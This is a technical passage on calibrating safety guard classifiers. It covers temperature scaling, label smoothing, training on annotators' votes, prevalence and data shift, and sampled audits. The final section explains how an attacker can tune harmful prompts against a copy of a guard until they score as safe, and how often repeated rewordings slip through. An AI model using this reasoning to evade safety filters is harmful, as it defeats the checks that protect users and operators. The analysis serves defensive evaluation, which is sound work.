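|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8 | 11.8 |

Hu reports that the error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The task was easier than the one Liu and colleagues set because the fitting and test data came from the same mixture, and because the general models were so overconfident that almost any large temperature would have helped. Hu did not rescale the four guard models.

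Llama-3.1-8B kept the highest ECE because it is strongly biased towards flagging. Its error rates imply that about 52% of its "harmful" verdicts on these balanced data were correct, compared with 66% of its "safe" ones. A single temperature rescales confidence in both verdicts by the same rule, whereas an offset could adjust them differently.

### Does smoothing leave less to correct?

In Müller and colleagues' 2019 experiments on ImageNet, temperature scaling calibrated the network slightly better than label smoothing did. A temperature of 1.4 cut ECE to 2.2%, while smoothing cut it to 3.5%. The researchers still concluded that smoothing could calibrate a network without temperature scaling.

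Two papers from 2021 then compared smoothed and unsmoothed networks after applying temperature scaling to both. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images. Those trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but those trained without it had the lowest afterwards. This held at every level of corruption. The paper describes smoothing as shifting confidence much as temperature scaling does, but without fitting the size of the shift to the data. It recommends training without smoothing and then rescaling.

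Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on three image datasets and one text dataset, 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to identify which discussion group a message came from. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Hard labels, rescaled | Smoothing | Smoothing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
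| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 0.95 | 2.72 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 3.11 | 5.85 | 5.22 |

Training on hard labels and then rescaling with a temperature did better than label smoothing on three datasets and about as well on CIFAR-100. Smoothing had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers chose the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before rescaling.

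They attribute the result to lost information. Late in training, a network starts to fit the difficult examples while smoothing limits its confidence on the easy ones. The two groups end up with similar logits, and no temperature can separate them again. As evidence, they show that top logits were much more spread out in networks trained on hard labels than in those trained with smoothing. They also measured ECE during training, using the best temperature at each stage. With smoothing, ECE began to rise partway through, and stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further.

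A simpler reason is that a single temperature can't undo smoothing, even if smoothing loses no information. If a guard model has perfectly fitted labels smoothed by 0.1, its logit gap for a prompt with a 90% chance of harm is 1.82 instead of the true 2.20, so the right temperature is 0.83. The right temperature is 0.60 for a prompt with a 99% chance and 0.42 for one with a 99.9% chance. A compromise of 0.60 gives the first prompt a score of 0.95, which is too high, and the last a score of 0.992, which is too low.

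Histogram binning, a more flexible correction, doesn't have this problem. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed among similar confidences. When Wang, Feng and Zhang tried it on 20 Newsgroups, ECE was 2.52% with hard labels and 2.67% with smoothing, so nearly all of the difference disappeared. On CIFAR-100, however, the hard-label model became better calibrated than the smoothed one, with an ECE of 1.27% compared with 2.01%. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from how smoothing changes the shape of the scores, which a better mapping can repair, and some from the information it erases.

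The researchers also tried the opposite of a confidence penalty, a loss that gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. This loss made overconfidence worse before temperature scaling, but after scaling it gave a lower ECE than ordinary cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, the smallest dataset, a mild confidence penalty worked best even after rescaling. Overconfidence during training is therefore less of a problem than it looks if a developer will rescale the model, but penalising it may still help when training data are scarce.

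### Rescaling to annotators' votes

A developer can also use soft labels to fit the temperature. This requires far fewer votes than training on soft labels, because only the held-out texts need them.

The best temperature depends on whether it is fitted to majority labels or to annotators' votes. Suppose every held-out verdict has a gap of 4. If 95% of the verdicts match the majority label, the best temperature for majority labels is 1.36, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If on average 85% of annotators agree with each verdict, the best temperature for the votes is 2.31, which gives a confidence of 0.85. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that majority labels generally lead to a lower temperature than votes do when the model is overconfident about disputed items.

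The experiments tested this on image classifiers with CIFAR-10H and on language models with ChaosNLI. Each ECE value is an average over 100 random draws, where each draw takes one annotator's answer per item as the true label. The table shows ECE in percent for four ways of fitting a single temperature.

| Classifier | Majority labels | All votes | One random vote per item | Softened majority labels |
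|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 2.65 |

Fitting a temperature with one vote per item worked as well as fitting it with 50 or 100. A temperature is one number for the whole dataset, so the chance errors in single votes average out. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 images were enough to fit it. Kohli's models needed 10 to 50 annotators per item because they had to learn which items people dispute.

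The method in the last column uses no votes. Tao and colleagues softened the majority labels by one minus the average probability the model gave to the majority answer. This works when that amount roughly matches how much people disagree, and it did little for one of their skin-lesion classifiers. A fixed amount of softening was less reliable. Smoothing the fitting labels by 0.1 improved both ChaosNLI models but raised ECE for the CIFAR-10H ResNet from 3.90% to 7.44%.

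Using a better target also mattered more than using a more flexible rescaling method. On all four classifiers in the table, Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than simple temperature scaling fitted to the same labels. None of this shows that votes are the right target for a guard model that enforces a written policy, since a split vote may then just be a mistake.

### A direct comparison on cyberbullying

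Tao and colleagues did not retrain any models. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared softened training labels with rescaling on the same data. The task was to grade the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments as mild (ordinary insults), moderate (intense attacks on someone's beliefs or values) or severe (threats, blackmail and the like).

Five annotators judged each comment. The study used 9,553 comments that at least three annotators had called bullying and where one severity level got more votes than any other. All five annotators chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments.

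The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa to read a comment along with the five before it. The models in the main comparison differ only in their training targets. Each model is scored by the Brier distance between its probabilities and the share of annotators who chose each level, summed over the three levels. This distance runs from 0 to 2, so the figures aren't comparable with the guard models' Brier scores above.

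| Training target | No rescaling | With a 12-number map |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Softening by distance between levels | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The map is Dirichlet calibration fitted to annotators' shares on other comments. Without the map, training on the shares cut the distance almost in half. Applying the map to the model trained on majority labels reduced the distance more, to 0.144. Training on the shares and then applying the map gave the smallest distance, 0.137.

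Ordinary smoothing helped little because it was much too weak for such disputed data. The third row uses another fixed rule, which puts more probability on neighbouring levels than on distant ones, so a "mild" label becomes about 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe. This rule uses no votes beyond the majority label, yet without rescaling it achieved 91% of the improvement from training on the real shares. Most of the benefit of the shares therefore came from softening the targets by roughly the right amount, not from knowing which comments people dispute.

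After the map had corrected the smoothed model, its final distance was practically the same as that of the model trained on majority labels, so smoothing neither helped nor reduced what the map could recover. This differs from the 2021 results, perhaps because a 12-number map can undo distortions that a temperature can't.

Bisharat and colleagues also followed the majority-label model through several kinds of correction:

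| Correction of the majority-label model | Brier distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.294 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| 12-number map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| Temperature fitted to annotators' shares | 0.161 |
| Average shares for each predicted level | 0.154 |
| 12-number map fitted to annotators' shares | 0.144 |
| Small network fitted to annotators' shares | 0.143 |

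Five votes are a sample of opinion, so even a model that exactly matched the views of all possible annotators would have a distance of about 0.069. A temperature fitted to majority labels closes half of the gap between the original model's distance and this minimum. The map fitted to shares closes 67%, and also training the model on the shares raises this to 70%.

The ordinary temperature may have had a small advantage. The paper's main text describes it as fitted on training data, but the appendix describes temperatures fitted on the test comments' own majority labels. This can hardly have mattered, because temperature scaling fits only one number and each test set has nearly a thousand comments.

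Fitting a single temperature to the annotators' shares worked slightly better than fitting 12 numbers to majority labels, which agrees with what Tao and colleagues found. Single votes were enough here too, since the map had a distance of 0.146 whether the researchers fitted it to one vote per comment or to all five.

The trained models barely improve on the simple correction in the fifth row of the table, which ignores the model's confidence. Whenever the model predicts "mild", the correction outputs the average split of votes among comments predicted to be mild, and it does the same for the other two levels. Its Brier distance is 0.154, about the same as the 0.155 from training on the shares without rescaling. A low Brier distance can therefore come mostly from matching the typical amount of disagreement.

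Training on the shares brought an improvement that rescaling couldn't. The improvement was small, from 0.144 to 0.137, but the model trained on shares did better with each of five random seeds. It also predicted a hidden fifth vote better than the majority-label model in all ten test sets. Its macro-F1, the average F1 score over the three levels, was also slightly higher, at 0.696 compared with 0.685.

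The map also worked on models that nobody had trained for the task. Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model, went from 0.342 to 0.149, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.160. The rescaled Qwen model was closer to the annotators than a model that was fine-tuned on their votes but not rescaled.

### Unanimous, severe and contested comments

The averages don't show how poorly the models did on unanimous comments, which are among those that matter most to a moderator. The models' distance from the annotators was 0.32 to 0.34 on these comments, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split three to two. A model that gives 60% to the level everyone chose and 40% to another has a distance of 0.32. Models trained on heavily disputed data rarely become certain, so they are underconfident when people all agree.

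Training on the shares brought no clear gain on the 487 comments whose majority label was severe. With the map applied to both models, the majority-label model was slightly closer to the annotators in six of the ten test sets. The overall improvement came from mild and moderate comments. The two models disagreed about the most likely level for 19% of comments, but about whether a comment was severe for only 2%. A platform that escalates only severe comments would therefore see little difference.

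The models also failed to identify contested comments, which Bisharat and colleagues define as those where no level got four of the five votes. The entropy of a model's prediction separated contested from clear comments with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. For the model trained on annotators' vote shares, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.12 with annotator disagreement, and rescaling raised it only to 0.14.

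Kohli found much higher correlations, up to 0.77 on DICES. The number of votes probably explains part of the difference, since five votes give a noisy estimate of disagreement and DICES has at least 58 per item. Also, about three-quarters of the comments in the cyberbullying data are contested, which leaves few clear ones for a model to contrast them with.

The model's own confidence was still useful for choosing which comments to send to a person. When moderators took the 30% of comments on which the model was least confident, its accuracy on the rest was 77.0%. Choosing the comments with the most disagreement among annotators, which no real system could know in advance, gave 75.0%. Combining the two gave 77.2%, which was not a significant improvement. The model made errors 1.9 times as often on contested comments, but disagreement among people is not the same as a likely error by the model.

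With half of the comments sent to moderators, the combination scored 82.8%, compared with 79.7% for confidence alone. Bisharat and colleagues warn that this gain is partly an artefact, because removing the most disputed comments also removes those with the least reliable majority labels, which makes the remaining test easier.

### Irony and abuse

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on EPIC, where annotators judged whether texts were ironic, and on ConvAbuse, which has five levels of abuse in conversations with chatbots. The table shows what percentage of the gap to the best possible distance each step had closed.

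| Dataset | Temperature | Map fitted to annotators' shares | Map and training on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying | 50 | 67 | 70 |
| EPIC (irony) | 63 | 63 | 67 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse) | 27 | 22 | 32 |

Temperature scaling produced most of the improvement on all three datasets, and the Dirichlet map improved on it only on cyberbullying. On ConvAbuse the map did worse than temperature scaling. A Dirichlet map for five levels has 30 parameters, so it may have overfitted.

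Of the three datasets, ConvAbuse is the closest to a guard model's setting, and it gives the weakest support to the advice in the paper's title. Rescaling with a temperature closed only about a quarter of the gap. Training on annotators' vote shares closed another five percentage points, a larger relative gain than on the other two datasets. Even so, more than two-thirds of the gap remained after every step.

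EPIC also records the annotators' gender, and men and women reached different majority verdicts on 26% of its texts. Training on the shares brought the model closer to both groups than rescaling alone did. However, the model was still further from women's judgements than from men's, by the same amount as with rescaling alone, because a model that gives one probability per text cannot match two groups that disagree.

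### What carries over to guard models

There is a strong case for trying rescaling first, though the size of the benefit will vary. Released guard models are overconfident, as was the cyberbullying model trained on majority labels, and temperature scaling corrects overconfidence. The little evidence from guard models also supports this choice, since temperature scaling did better than paraphrase training in Pinneri and Louizos's tests.

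Annotators' votes should matter less for most guard models than they did for cyberbullying, because many of a guard model's inputs are plainly harmless or harmful. When annotators mostly agree, their vote shares are close to the majority label, so fitting or training on the shares changes less. The underconfidence on unanimous comments would also be a more serious fault in a guard model, because such cases would make up most of its inputs.

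Rescaling can't improve the ranking, however, so a guard model that scores a new kind of attack below ordinary chat will still do so afterward. Fixing that requires changing the model. Training on votes might help, though it raised macro-F1 on cyberbullying by only about one percentage point.

For a developer with a finished guard model, the sensible first step is to label a few hundred texts from its own traffic and fit a temperature and an offset. The offset matters because many guard models make far more false negatives than false positives. If the score is meant to show how many people would object, one label per text from a randomly chosen annotator is enough for the fit. A developer who already has several votes for each training text can also train on them at almost no extra cost, but these results don't justify buying votes for a whole training set just to improve calibration.

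## Does calibration survive a change in the data?

A guard model calibrated on one set of texts is often badly calibrated on another. Recalibrating it is simple if only the share of harmful texts has changed and the operator knows the new share. Most other changes require new labels, and some a new model.

A deployed guard model can meet four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
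| New topics or languages | The chatbot opens to users in another country | Covariate shift |
| New model writing the responses | The operator replaces the chatbot | Covariate shift, often with a new prevalence |
| New policy for the same content | The operator starts to allow advice on safer drug use | Concept shift |
| New prevalence | A guard trained on half harmful data meets ordinary traffic | Prior probability shift |

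*Shift Happens* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the right probability for each input the same. The paper notes that this shift can hurt any classifier that falls short of the best possible one. A guard model has usually learned the probabilities well only for the kinds of text it trained on.

A new policy changes the right answers. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.9 to both a request for cocaine and a question about testing pills for contamination. If the new policy allows the question, the two texts need different scores, but rescaling can't separate them because equal scores stay equal.

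### Correcting for prevalence

The share of harmful text is usually far higher in a guard model's training data than in use. Over-representing a rare class in this way is the most common cause of prior probability shift, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper on medical prediction.

Suppose 19 in 1,000 harmful messages and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones contain a certain pattern. In data that are half harmful, 95% of the messages with this pattern are harmful, so a calibrated guard gives them a score of 0.95. If only 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, the pattern occurs in 19 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so only 1.9% of the messages with it are harmful.

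In general, let π be the old prevalence and π′ the new one. The corrected harm score *p*′ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into an offset to the logit gap:

$$g' = g + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If the old data were half harmful, the last term is zero. If one item in 1,000 is harmful in the new data, the offset is ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. This lowers the gap for a score of 0.95 from 2.9 to −4.0, which corresponds to 1.9%. A temperature can't make this correction, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

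| Score calibrated on half harmful data | Meaning if 10% is harmful | If 1% is | If 0.1% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction keeps texts in the same order, so a threshold chosen for a 1% false alarm rate still has that rate. But the share of flags that are right depends on how common harmful messages are. If the guard catches 80% of harmful messages at that threshold, 99% of its flags are right on the balanced data, but only 7% are right when one message in 1,000 is harmful.

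The formula assumes that the original scores were calibrated, and small errors matter much more after a large offset. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the prevalence changes, but the error in the probability can grow or shrink. Suppose an overconfident guard gives our pattern a gap of 5 instead of 2.9. On balanced data, its score is 0.993 instead of 0.95, a difference few operators would notice. After the offset, the score is 13% instead of 1.9%. Operators should therefore fit a temperature before adding the offset.

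Label smoothing makes the correction harder. A classifier that perfectly fits labels smoothed by 0.1 never scores above 0.95. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, adding the offset directly would therefore give even a certainly harmful example a probability of only 1.9%. The operator has to undo the smoothing first, which magnifies small differences between scores near 0.95. At the same prevalence, a smoothed score of 0.949 becomes a probability of 47%, while 0.945 becomes 15%.

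The formula also assumes that harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. This is doubtful for guard models, because safety datasets often include harmless prompts chosen for sounding dangerous, while most real traffic is about everyday topics such as homework or recipes. If only 1 in 10,000 ordinary harmless messages had the pattern above, instead of 1 in 1,000, 16% of the messages with it would be harmful, but the standard correction would still give 1.9%.

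The correction is easy to apply to LLaDA-Guard because its harm scores are calculated as if harmful and harmless texts were equally common. An operator only has to add the log-odds of the real share of harmful texts. But *Safety Reconstructed* also notes that this share is often unknown.

### A new model writing the responses

Calibration can change a lot when an operator replaces the chatbot. Liu and colleagues grouped 540 responses to HarmBench's jailbreak attacks by the model that wrote them. The table shows the lowest and highest ECE for each guard across ten response models.

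| Guard model | Lowest ECE (%) | Highest ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 (Llama 2) | 49.4 (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8 (Qwen) | 39.4 (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama 2) |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 17.4 (Qwen) | 36.3 (Starling) |
| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0 (Qwen) | 30.1 (Solar) |
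| MD-Judge | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) |

Each response model supplied only 33 to 69 responses, so chance accounts for part of these ranges. If a guard is nearly certain of every verdict, its ECE is close to its error rate. On that assumption, the standard error of the difference between WildGuard's highest and lowest ECE is about 7 percentage points. The 28-point gap is hard to explain by chance alone, even though picking the extremes of ten figures exaggerates it.

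Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise poorly when trained on a single model's responses. The first Llama Guard fits this, since it was trained on responses from Meta's models and was best calibrated on Llama 2. But the Aegis guards, which were trained on responses from one Mistral model, have narrower ranges than WildGuard and HarmBench-Mistral, which were trained on more varied responses.

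The responses themselves may matter more. Seven of the nine guards had their lowest ECE on Qwen's responses, and four had their highest on Koala's. In a separate test, every guard had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's responses, which Liu and colleagues attribute to clear, easily judged refusals. On GPT-3.5's responses, ECE ranged from zero to 39.1%. A guard can therefore look well calibrated just because the chatbot it checks rarely complies with harmful requests.

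### A borrowed temperature and a local one

An operator without labelled data may want to reuse a temperature from another dataset. Liu and colleagues tested two temperatures on the WildGuardMix test set, one fitted on XSTest and the other on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Guard model and task | Original | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 local examples |
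|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The local temperature always gave better calibration than the borrowed one, which made two of the three guards worse calibrated on responses. Averaged over the ten response models, the borrowed temperature lowered a guard's ECE by only 2.7 percentage points at most, and it raised MD-Judge's slightly.

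Even with a local temperature, ECE on prompts stayed above 16%. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues capped the temperature at 5. Another is that these guards produce many more false negatives than false positives, so they need an offset as well as a temperature. The experiment covers only one dataset, but it suggests that 100 labels from the data a guard will be used on improve calibration more than 450 labels from other data.

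### New formats and policies

Calibration can also get much worse when a guard has to judge a new kind of input. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its ECE was between 2% and 9% on eight standard sets of prompts and responses. It was 49% on ATBench, which contains records of AI agents using tools, and about 40% on two benchmarks where the guard has to apply a policy supplied with the input.

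Specialised training didn't carry over well to ATBench. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard trained to detect policy violations, had an ECE of 8% and 15% on the policy benchmarks but 45% on ATBench. Its F1 score on ATBench was only 9.8, so it probably missed nearly all the unsafe records.

Pham and colleagues then fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, most of them rewritten in several formats: a prompt, a response, a longer conversation, and the records of one or more agents. The classification loss uses hard labels, but another term sets a softer target for the model's confidence. For each version of a case, this target is the average probability that the model gives to the right label on the other versions. If the model gives the right label a probability of 95% for the prompt and 55% for the agent record, the target for a third version is 75%. The loss penalises confidence above the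 target more heavily than confidence below it.

This made it possible to compare calibrating during training with rescaling afterwards, a comparison rarely made for guard models. The table shows the fine-tuned model's ECE in percent.

| Calibration method | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Thermometer, a learned rescaling method | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
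| Confidence target in training | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Training with the confidence target did much better than a single temperature. Pham and colleagues fitted that temperature on their own synthetic validation data, so it too came from data other than the benchmarks. Fitting one on each benchmark could have narrowed the gap. Thermometer, trained on the same synthetic data, came within about three percentage points of the confidence target on every benchmark. It therefore achieved most of the advantage over a single temperature without changing the training loss.

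The confidence target applies to whichever verdict the model chose, even a wrong one, and this flaw could matter on other data. If the model is 60% sure of a wrong verdict but gets the other versions right with 90% confidence, the target pushes up its confidence in the wrong verdict. The classification loss pushes that confidence down, and the results suggest that it mostly outweighs this effect.

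### Ranking on unfamiliar datasets

A score can lose its calibration on new data and still be useful for choosing which verdicts to check. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) considered operators who aren't allowed to read their users' messages and so can't label them. They trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is right, using 13 public datasets on harmful content and attacks. In each run, they left one dataset out of training and tested on it.

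The 15 pairings of five such models with three guards had average ECEs between 20.6% and 35.4% on the held-out datasets, so none of them gave probabilities that could be trusted as stated. The best pairing still ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one 78% of the time, but the weakest did so only 55% of the time.

The ranking was good enough to select a subset of verdicts with a lower error rate. The three guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled items. With the best added model for each guard, an operator could accept 24% to 36% of the verdicts and keep the error rate among them at or below 10%. But choosing a cut-off requires labeled data, and a cut-off chosen on old data may allow more errors on new traffic. These results are for the added models, not the guards' own harm scores, which Faulkner and colleagues did not use.

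### Smoothing and rescaling under shift

Most research on how data shift affects calibration has used images. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even when a classifier keeps some of its accuracy. For text, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Desai and Durrett for the finding that fine-tuned language models are relatively well calibrated on data like their training data, but that finding doesn't extend to new kinds of data.

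Softened labels could help when the data changes, because a classifier's accuracy often falls on new data while its confidence stays high. Smoothing lowers that confidence, which can bring it closer to the classifier's accuracy on new data, even if it leaves the classifier slightly underconfident on familiar data.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife photos from new places. They trained 420 models and compared five losses:

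- ordinary cross-entropy on hard labels
- label smoothing of 0.05
- entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over the classes
- smoothing and entropy regularisation together
- focal loss

For networks trained from scratch, combining smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks without rescaling. In two tasks, its ECE was half that of hard labels. Neither method was as consistent alone. The combination also had the lowest Brier score in six tasks, so it didn't improve ECE just by reducing accuracy.

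After rescaling, the advantage disappeared, and no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that a developer who rescales the model doesn't need a special training loss. The 2021 experiments on corrupted images also suggested this. The test with sketches gives another reason for caution, because smoothing made confident errors more common there.

The best way to rescale a single network was to mix unrelated images into the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues used photos of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift even for X-rays and tissue samples, which look nothing like the textures. A simple temperature fitted this way did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. But calibration on familiar data often got worse, as one would expect if the unrelated images make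 the network less confident in general.

The trick doesn't transfer easily to guard models. A photo of tree bark belongs to none of the classes in a chest X-ray task, so a network should be unsure about it. But when a text is unrelated to safety, the right answer for a guard is "safe". Adding such texts to the calibration data as examples of uncertainty would wrongly teach the guard to be unsure about most of its traffic.

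Two other results may apply better to guard models. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whatever the calibration method. Most guard models start from a pretrained language model. Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped, especially when each network had its own temperature before averaging. But running three guards takes three times as much compute, which is a serious drawback for a model that checks every message.

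### Recalibrating from unlabelled traffic

If only the prevalence has changed, an operator can try to estimate it without labels. Iqbal and colleagues tested a standard method called expectation-maximisation. For a guard with two verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Average the guard's harm scores on the old data, and use this as the old prevalence.
2. Guess a prevalence for the new traffic, and correct every new score with the odds formula.
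3. Average the corrected scores, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

The first step uses the guard's average score instead of the true share of harmful items. Suppose a guard's scores average 0.5 on old data that were only 30% harmful. If nothing changes, the new scores will also average 0.5. The method correctly finds no shift if it starts from 0.5, but if it started from 0.3, it would treat the guard's bias as a rise in the share of harmful items. In the experiments, starting from the true share made ECE worse than no correction on the two datasets where the models were most biased.

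Iqbal and colleagues applied the method to several "typed decision models", which output probabilities over a list of options without writing any text. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset with three classes, they resampled the test set into many different class mixes. The commercial model Jev had an average ECE of 27.1% on these mixes. The label-free method alone lowered it only to 25.4%, but lowered it to 7.1% when they first fitted a temperature and an offset for each class on labelled data.

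Jev's ECE was already 27.9% on the original test set, so most of its calibration error did not come from the shift. Moderate changes in prevalence usually added less than 1.5 percentage points to a model's ECE. Some individual class mixes were much more harmful. In one, the error rate among the hate speech verdicts that Jev's threshold accepted rose by 22 percentage points.

This was a favourable test for the correction, because resampling changes only how common each class is. The shifts were also mild compared with a fall in the share of harmful examples from half to one in 1,000. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before their scores can be used to estimate prevalence. Calibrating them takes labelled data, so even the label-free methods work best when some labels are available.

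The prevalence of rare harm is especially hard to estimate from unlabelled data. A simpler method counts the guard's flags and subtracts the expected false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged 65.1% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and 4.4% of the harmless ones. If those rates held in traffic with one harmful prompt in 1,000, it would flag 4.46% of all prompts, and the method would estimate the prevalence correctly. But if the false alarm rate in that traffic were 4.0% and the method still assumed 4.4%, the estimated prevalence would be negative.

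*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a more complete failure in a small classifier that uses a video model's internal state to predict whether the model has seen enough to answer. The classifier's ECE was 10% to 14% on familiar data and 81% on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. Estimating prevalence without labels couldn't fix this, because the estimate starts from the share of positive verdicts at the same threshold that failed. Temperature scaling couldn't either, because it doesn't change the verdicts.

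If the inputs have changed but the prevalence hasn't, an operator can give more weight to old labelled texts that resemble the new traffic, then refit the temperature. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, this requires that the right labels for a given text stay the same and that the old data cover every kind of text in the new data. If the old data has only English prompts, for example, no weighting can make it represent new Korean ones.

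### Small audited samples

A small labelled sample of current traffic avoids most of these assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that Li and Yang found that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new data can recover most of the lost calibration. That is plausible where harm is common, but if only one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no harmful messages.

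An operator can get more from the same effort by sampling separately from high, middle and low scores. Suppose a guard handles 100,000 messages in a day, and reviewers label 100 from each band:

| Harm score | Messages | Harmful among 100 reviewed | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 300 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 700 | 2 | 14 |
| Below 0.1 | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |

The audit shows that a message scoring above 0.9 has about a 30% chance of being harmful, an estimate precise enough to correct those scores. It also puts the prevalence of harmful messages at about 0.1%. But its estimate for low-scoring messages is very uncertain. Finding no harmful messages among 100 is compatible with a rate of up to nearly 3%, or almost 3,000 missed messages. To lower that limit to 100 missed messages, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 low-scoring messages and find none harmful.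 Correcting the scores that lead to blocking therefore requires reviewing far fewer messages than checking the scores that let messages through.

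## Does calibration survive inputs chosen to deceive the classifier?

Calibration fails when someone picks inputs to deceive the classifier. It holds only on average over a set of texts, and an attacker can change which texts the classifier receives.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary prompts get a harm score of 0.02 and 200 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. An attacker then writes many versions of harmful requests, runs them through a copy of the guard, and sends only those that score 0.02. If the attacker sends 300 of these harmful prompts, then 500 of the 10,300 prompts with this score are harmful, or 4.9%. If the attacker sends 10,000, the harmful share is 51%.

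A calibration map takes only the score as input. A score of 0.02 should map to 2% for the ordinary prompts and nearly 100% for the attacker's, so no fixed map can be right for both. Correcting for prevalence doesn't help either, because that correction assumes harmful texts keep their usual distribution of scores.

An attacker may get past the guard simply by trying enough times. Suppose a guard catches 95% of wordings of a harmful request, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one wording gets through is 23% after five attempts and 92% after 50. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore help more than recalibrating, but it can't stop an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy of the guard.

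### What rescaling and smoothing do to a wrong score

A temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't make the classifier catch an attack it missed. Even a temperature of 100 would raise the attacker's score of 0.02 only to 0.49.

Adding an offset of 4 to the logit gap changes the verdict by raising the score from 0.02 to 0.53. The guard would then flag the attacker's 300 prompts and the 200 ordinary harmful ones, but also 9,800 harmless prompts.

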